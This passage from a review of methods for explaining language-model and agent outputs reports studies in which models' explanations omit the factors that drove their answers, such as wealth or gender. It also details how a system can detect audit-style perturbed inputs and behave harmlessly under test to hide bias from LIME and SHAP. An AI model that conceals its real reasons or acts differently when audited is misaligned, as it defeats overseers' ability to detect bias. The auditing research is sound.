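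Bogdan and colleagues applied this to DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a small open reasoning model. They chose ten mathematics problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or returned to an earlier step had the most influence on the answer, while those that recalled facts or carried out calculations had less.

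An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Calculations seem most important by that measure, because the forced answer changes as soon as the model writes the result. But an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost inevitable, and resampling includes that effect when it measures the plan's importance.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal this sentence's effect, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

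These results may not apply to easier problems, where the model would reach the same answer by many routes and every sentence would seem unimportant. A model can also drop a plan and return to it a few sentences later, so a follow-up, *Thought Branches* (2025), resamples repeatedly to measure how resilient a sentence is. The method also takes a lot of computation. An average solution had 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so sampling 100 continuations from each sentence generates roughly 30 million tokens for one response.

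Resampling uses only text, but the user must be able to read the reasoning and make the model continue it from a chosen point. OpenAI launched its reasoning model o1 in 2024 with summaries instead of the full reasoning, and Google and Anthropic introduced summaries for their models in 2025. The model continues from its full reasoning, so outsiders who see only a summary can't use this method. They can still change the prompt and let the model reason again each time, which measures the prompt's total effect but doesn't show which reasoning step transmitted it.

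### Which tool mattered?

An agent is a language model that can call tools, often over many steps. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats the available tools as the units. It runs the agent with different subsets of tools, chosen as in TokenSHAP, and compares each response with the original by embedding similarity. It then estimates a Shapley value for each tool.

The experiments used GPT-4o mini and eight tools from the API-Bank benchmark, including a calculator, a stock price service and a Wikipedia search.

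| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Three repetitions on nine prompts, three tools | Average cosine similarity of 0.945 between the scores |
| Removing the highest-scoring tool | Similarity to the original response fell by 0.67 |
| Removing the lowest-scoring tool | Similarity fell by 0.05 |
| Adding four irrelevant tools | Average score of 0.53 for the expected tool, 0.07 for irrelevant ones |
| Expected tool ranked first, with the irrelevant tools added | 6 of 7 prompts |

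The removal test is partly circular, because the scores are based on what happens when a tool is missing. The repeatability result comes from only three tools, which have eight subsets. As with TokenSHAP, the number of runs grows quickly with the number of tools. Testing half of all subsets takes about 130 runs for eight tools, but over 500,000 for 20.

For the test prompt "Calculate (5+6)*3", the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98. GPT-4o mini can probably work this out without a calculator. If so, removing the tool changed the wording of the reply more than the result. Checking whether the answer was still 33 without the tool would show whether this happened.

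Running an agent 130 times also repeats its actions. One of the tools in the experiments books hotels, so repeated runs could make many unwanted reservations. A company would need a test environment or recorded tool results to avoid this, but recorded results again hold part of the history constant. AgentSHAP also scores the tools an agent could use, not the results it received. Horovicz notes that it ignores the order of tool calls and doesn't cover conversations with several turns.

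### Explaining a single action

Other work starts from a record of everything an agent did. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides such a record into user messages, thoughts, tool calls, observations and memories. One baseline in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) is leave-one-out, applied to the agent's history instead of a prompt. Because this baseline rescores the agent's action, it needs access to probabilities and leaves later steps fixed.

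*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) rejects removing a step because a record with a missing step is unlike anything the agent normally encounters. It proposes resampling the step from the unchanged agent, as Bogdan and colleagues do with sentences, so that each new sample is something the agent could have done. However, if the agent takes the same step nearly every time, resampling will seldom show what would have happened after a different one.

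A list of scores may also combine answers to several questions. If an agent cancels a hotel reservation, the user's complaint might explain why it cancelled instead of changing the date, while a database result explains where it got the reservation number. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) argues that a method needs to be given the aspect of the action to explain, because components can seem crucial for different reasons. A question with a foil, such as "Why cancel instead of changing the date?", would serve the same purpose.

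Long records make it hard to trace information to its origin. If a user states a booking number in the first turn and the agent repeats it in the fifth, removing the first mention still leaves the copy. This may be why ContextCite, the regression method that removes random parts of the context, did poorly on this task in *Tokengeist* (2026). In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, it found 41.6% of the original sources, while a search by semantic similarity found 59.3%. ContextCite also needed 64 passes through the model for each explanation. *Tokengeist* describes a way to trace copied information back by finding the turns an action depended on, then explaining those turns in the same way until it reaches text the agent did not write.

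### Available software and current models

ICX360, IBM's open-source toolkit, combines MExGen, CELL and the gradient-based Token Highlighter. It can divide prompts into words, phrases or sentences and draw perturbation curves. Its tutorials cover retrieval, text generation and prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards. CELL users can choose among four ways to compare the new response with the old one. The toolkit supports models run through the Hugging Face library or vLLM. Both host open models, so explaining a closed commercial chatbot would probably require extra code. None of the three methods replays a conversation or resamples reasoning.

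ICX360, Captum and ContextCite can all explain a full response. Wei and colleagues compare ICX360, their own tool, with six others and conclude that only ICX360 can do this, although they also describe Captum as able to. ICX360's clearer advantage over Captum is that it works with text alone.

Published tests of these methods lag behind the models people use. CELL was tested on Llama 3.1 and AgentSHAP on GPT-4o mini. Some removal experiments have included newer models, with Li and colleagues using GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and Zhou and colleagues using GPT-5.5. These experiments removed or replaced replies and suggestions directly, without LIME, SHAP or a counterfactual search. They show that such interventions are possible on recent commercial models, but not that the more elaborate methods produce accurate scores or edits for them.

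## Testing whether the explanations are faithful and useful

People who call an explanation good may mean any of four things, and each needs its own kind of test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| It predicts how the output changes after further edits | Edit the prompt in new ways and compare the results with the scores |
| It identifies what caused the output | Plant a known cause and check whether the method finds it |
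| People find it convincing | Ask them |
| People do something better with it | Give it to some people and not to others, and compare how well they do a task |

Perturbation curves, which several of the studies so far relied on, support only the claim about prediction.

### What a perturbation curve rewards

In the bridge notice, sentences A and B each say that the bridge closes on Monday, and C names the contractor. Removing the sentences in the order A, B, C gives a curve with an area of 0.5, because the date is lost at the second removal. The order A, C, B gives only 0.17, because the date isn't lost until the third. A method therefore scores higher if it identifies both A and B as important, which leave-one-out can't do.

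Now suppose the chatbot needs both A and B to work out the date. Removing A is enough to lose the answer, so the order of the other two sentences doesn't affect the curve. The ranking A, C, B gets the same area as A, B, C (0.83), although B is essential and C is irrelevant. A curve follows a single order of removal, so for 30 sentences it covers only 30 of the roughly one billion possible shortened prompts.

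A more serious criticism is that the test largely repeats the experiment that produced the scores. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP delete units and record the effect, and the curve is made the same way. This favours a method fitted on deletions over one fitted on rewrites, regardless of which describes the model better. In Pham and colleagues' test on film reviews, two methods swapped ranks when the test replaced words instead of deleting them. Similarly, MExGen's explanations generally scored best when the same scalarizer was used to produce and grade them.

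But this match doesn't explain all of MExGen's success. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* also reports tests on DistilBART and Flan-T5-Large in which C-LIME's explanations were produced with BERTScore but were evaluated with log probability. C-LIME could still beat PartitionSHAP, which had the advantage of being evaluated with the same measure it used for its explanations.

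Perturbation tests also have a good justification, since these explanations are meant to predict the effects of interventions. A LIME coefficient estimates what happens when a word is missing, so the obvious check is to remove the word. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to explanations in general in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, and note that LIME and SHAP fit their scores to predict the model's outputs on nearby inputs.

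The defence works if the claim stays that narrow. But few users want to know how a chatbot responds to a prompt with a fifth of its words deleted. They care more about the next prompt they might write, so a stronger evaluation would fit the scores on deletions and test them on realistic edits.

### Planting a cause

Researchers can test whether a method finds what actually produced the output by planting a cause. Examples include the "However" that made a translation model use "tu" and the instruction hidden in ContextCite's documents. Other parts of the prompt also affect the output, but nobody knows by how much, so this test can't check how the method ranks anything except the planted cause.

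Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, avoided this limitation by building the whole model. One of their classifiers labels defendants as high or low risk using only their race, so the correct score for every other feature is zero. LIME passed this test. For one defendant, it gave race a coefficient of −0.42 and the other features an average of 0.

A method that finds a planted instruction that takes over the whole response might still miss a sentence that changes the answer in one run out of five, or a fact that appears twice in the prompt. Planting weaker causes and duplicates would show where each method starts to fail. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions against assuming that one measure of faithfulness works across types of explanation, models and tasks. Similarly, a method that finds one type of planted cause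 may not find others.

### Models that behave differently under test

Slack and colleagues built the race-only classifier to hide its bias from LIME and SHAP. Because perturbed inputs look unusual, the researchers could train a detector to tell them from ordinary records. The system applies the biased rule to ordinary records and a harmless rule to perturbed ones. For the defendant in the example, LIME now gave race a score of 0 and an irrelevant feature 0.42. The method worked against LIME on nearly every test record in three datasets, and against SHAP on most.

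An explanation can therefore predict the effect of perturbations and still get the cause wrong. LIME's explanation was correct about what the system did with altered records, so it would probably score well on a perturbation curve. But it left out the only feature that affected real defendants.

These experiments used tables of data, not chatbots. But prompts with half their words missing are easy to recognise, as are several hundred nearly identical prompts from one account. A company with something to hide could in principle make its chatbot respond differently to them, although some users' clumsy prompts would trigger the same behaviour.

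To stop a developer from picking altered prompts that make the model look good, an outside party could compute the explanations. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* recommends that this party choose the altered prompts itself and have a large budget of queries. Black-box methods suit this arrangement.

Running LIME or SHAP independently would not be enough to stop the attack by Slack and colleagues, who assume that a regulator already does this. The system contains a detector that recognises the regulator's queries, so the regulator also needs queries that look like ordinary use. In the experiments, the attack failed when the detector could not tell altered records from real ones. Changing LIME's settings did not stop the attack, but a system designed to deceive LIME did not deceive SHAP. An auditor should therefore use more than one method, keep the choice secret and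 include realistic edits, such as changing one fact in a fluent prompt. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

### Asking the model to rank its own input

Asking the model what influenced it takes much less computation than any of these methods. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* compared the two approaches on news summaries. The experimenters showed each model its own summary and the article, divided into the same numbered units that MExGen used, and asked it to list the units most important for the summary, in order. The table shows the area under the perturbation curve (AUPC).

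| Dataset | Model | Scalarizer | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3 | Log probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | Granite-3.3 | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
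| CNN/Daily Mail | DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

C-LIME beats the model's own ranking in every row, but its lead depends heavily on the scalarizer. For Granite, C-LIME's area is at least twice that of the model's own ranking when the scalarizer is log probability, but only 24% to 34% larger when it is BARTScore. This may be partly because the prompt never mentioned log probability. A model asked which passages were important might reasonably list those that supplied the content, but a ranking also scores higher on log probability if it finds the passages that determined the exact wording.

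The ranking that DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, gives when asked nearly matches C-LIME on CNN/Daily Mail, where it ties with leave-one-out. On XSUM, C-LIME still leads it by 21%. For an article with 30 sentences and 150 phrases, C-LIME would take about 180 queries in this setup, while asking the model takes one. Asking may be good enough for a rough idea of which passages mattered to a capable model, particularly if the user then removes the top few to check.

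### Asking the model for a counterfactual

A model can also suggest what change to its input would change its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such suggestions are correct, using three simple prediction tasks with two to four features each. In one task, the model uses a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to judge whether it costs more than $1.5 million.

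Limiting the features to a few values each leaves only 1,600 possible houses, so the experimenters asked each model about every one. They then knew which changes would alter its answer and which of those was smallest. Next, they asked the model to suggest a change and gave it the changed input in a new conversation, where it couldn't see its earlier answer.

To measure the size of a change, they used Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. For example, there are four features and the number of bedrooms runs from one to five, so adding one bedroom and changing nothing else is a distance of 1/4 divided by 4, or about 0.06. The overshoot is how much further the model's suggestion goes than the smallest change that works. The table shows the results for OpenAI's o3, with figures in the order income, house prices and heart disease.

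| | Asked for a change | Asked for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that altered the answer | 100%, 100%, 100% | About 40% |
| Average overshoot, when the answer changed | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Suggestions that were exactly the smallest | 4%, 0%, 0% | 26%, 24%, 18% |

When o3 wasn't asked to keep the change small, it tended to suggest a large one that would work. When the answer had to become "above $1.5 million", it suggested the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. This changes the answer, but we learn almost nothing from it about what the model classes as expensive. When asked for the smallest change, o3 usually suggested one that was too small to change the answer.

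The other six models had the same problem, and none found the exact smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because o3 identified the closest of four houses correctly in all 1,000 trials. Unstable predictions can't fully explain it either, because 91.4% of Llama 3.3 70B's failed suggestions on the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the prediction task.

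The models seem to lack the ability to predict their own answers. In 30 samples, DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning never included an attempt to predict its answer for the changed house, and it often read like an explanation of some other model. Explicitly instructing the model to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

Counterfactual search avoids this problem by sending each changed input to the model. The two approaches also work well together, because a model's suggestion gives the search a starting point that takes few queries to get. One further query shows whether the suggested change alters the answer, and undoing its parts one at a time shows which were necessary.

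### Checking the reasons a model gives

Most chatbot explanations are free text, with no ranking or changed prompt to test. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, checked whether the factors a model mentions are the ones that affect its answers. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 runs, and its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender. When the experimenters swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time.

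To measure this more generally, they had GPT-4o list the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They sampled 50 responses to each version. The effect of a concept $C$ with value $c$ in question $x$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers before and after the change:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\;\|\;p(Y\mid x)\,\bigr].$$

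Here $\mathcal C'$ is the set of alternative values and $Y$ is the model's answer. The experimenters also counted how often the explanations cited each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and how often they are cited, so it is high if the explanations most often cite the concepts that most affect the model's answers. Because a question may contain only a few concepts, the experimenters used a statistical model to pool information across questions.

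In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were at a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with measurements while the rich man checked the oven. The question was which man was generally incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
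| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |
| Faithfulness score | 0.72 | | −0.34 | |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and cited the ambiguity of the question. But when the question didn't mention wealth, the model often picked the man who had asked for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model cautious when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations hide this. GPT-3.5 gets a much better score even though its explanations almost never mention wealth, which had a substantial effect on its answers. Someone checking for social bias therefore needs the scores for each concept as well as the overall score.

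Across 30 questions about social bias, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On 30 medical questions, the same models scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34. The intervals are wide (on social bias, 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The individual omissions are more informative. In one medical case, the patient's mental state had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations.

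This test judges the model's explanation by the effect of an edit, so it shares the weaknesses of leave-one-out. Suppose a model rejects a job candidate who lacks both a licence and experience, and either lack would be reason enough. Changing only one has no effect, so a truthful explanation that cites both would seem unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated, and suggest changing several at once.

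### Using a model's reasons to predict its behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested explanations by how well they help an observer predict the model. The observer, itself a language model, sees a question and the explained model's answer, then guesses how that model will answer a similar question. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

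$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}.$$

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The test used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, including medical records and moral dilemmas. The similar questions described other real cases, and in most of the datasets they differed from the original in at most two features. This avoids unnatural text and allows more than one change at a time.

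Explanations from all 18 models helped, with gains of 11% to 36.5%. The models included Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, which are newer than the models in most tests of LIME and SHAP on generated text. But 5% to 15% were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the genders, it swerved.

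A gain in prediction doesn't show that a model has described its own reasoning, because the gain was nearly as large when the explanation came from another model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models, the largest difference for any family. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this difference, which appears in all five families, as evidence of self-knowledge. But another model can provide about nine-tenths of the gain by reading the question and answer and giving a sensible reason.

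These results are compatible with the failures of self-generated counterfactuals. An explanation that mentions age can help an observer guess that the model will give an older patient a different diagnosis, even if the model cannot identify the age at which its answer would change.

Randomness also limits what such tests can show. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that single runs are not definitive evidence of faithfulness, because a model's answers and explanations can vary between runs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues used one response per question but estimated the effect of this variation for two models. For Qwen3-32B, the measured gain was 35.6%, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 77.8%. Random variation explains some of the shortfall from 100%, but not most of it.

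The tasks all had two possible answers, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe the extension to free text as an open problem. They also don't compare self-explanations with LIME or SHAP scores. Giving observers each kind of explanation for the same answers would compare them more fairly than AUPC does, because AUPC is closer to what LIME and SHAP are fitted to do.

### What practitioners found convincing

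In the user study in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company compared explanations of DistilBART's news summaries. They saw an article, its summary and two versions of the article with the influential passages highlighted, then chose the version that better explained how the model had generated the summary.

On average, 57% chose the version based on BERTScore and 35% the one based on log probability, while the rest considered them identical. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% log probability. In the automated tests, however, log probability was the best scalarizer across different ways of grading.

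The automated test and the participants' ratings disagree even more clearly when scoring methods are compared. For DistilBART on the same dataset, L-SHAP had an AUPC of 13.8, C-LIME 13.6 and PartitionSHAP 9.4. Yet participants rated L-SHAP lowest for fidelity, and their ratings of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

Participants couldn't measure fidelity because they couldn't remove a sentence and see what DistilBART wrote without it. They could only compare the highlights with their own idea of what a summary should be based on. This tests plausibility, and it penalises faithful explanations of models that work in strange ways. For example, LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier highlighted "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with atheism. Someone judging by plausibility might have rejected that explanation, although it correctly showed a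 fault in the classifier.

The paper acknowledges that the study measures perception and not necessarily fidelity, but still infers from the result that access to a model's text alone may sometimes be no worse than access to its probabilities. The votes can't establish that. BERTScore compares the content of summaries, while log probability also depends on their exact wording. Participants may have preferred BERTScore's highlights because they wanted to know where the content came from. If so, the study is evidence about what people want explained.

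### Whether people do better with an explanation

People can find an explanation convincing even if it doesn't help them with a task. In Yin and Neubig's experiment with graduate students, adding a foil made erasure explanations seem much more useful but barely improved the students' guesses about GPT-2's next word. They guessed slightly better with an explanation than without one, but they were choosing between two words, which is much easier than predicting how a chatbot will answer a new prompt.

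Other evidence of usefulness comes from tests without human readers. Using ContextCite's scores to select the sentences given to a model improved its answers, and the observers that benefited from self-explanations were language models. Both results show that the explanations contain usable information, but not that a person looking at a highlighted page would find it and act on it.

A direct test of whether highlights help with debugging is to plant a fault, such as a misleading sentence in a retrieved document, and measure how quickly people find it with and without them. The test should also include a group that sees random highlights, because any intervention may help a little, as paraphrasing random sentences did in Goethals and colleagues' story experiment.

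Trust is harder to evaluate because more of it isn't always better. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people accept 70% of each. If highlights raise both rates to 90%, people accept 72 right answers instead of 56, but also 18 wrong ones instead of 14. Trust measured by a survey would increase, although people are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. To show that the highlights help, researchers would have to find that people accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.
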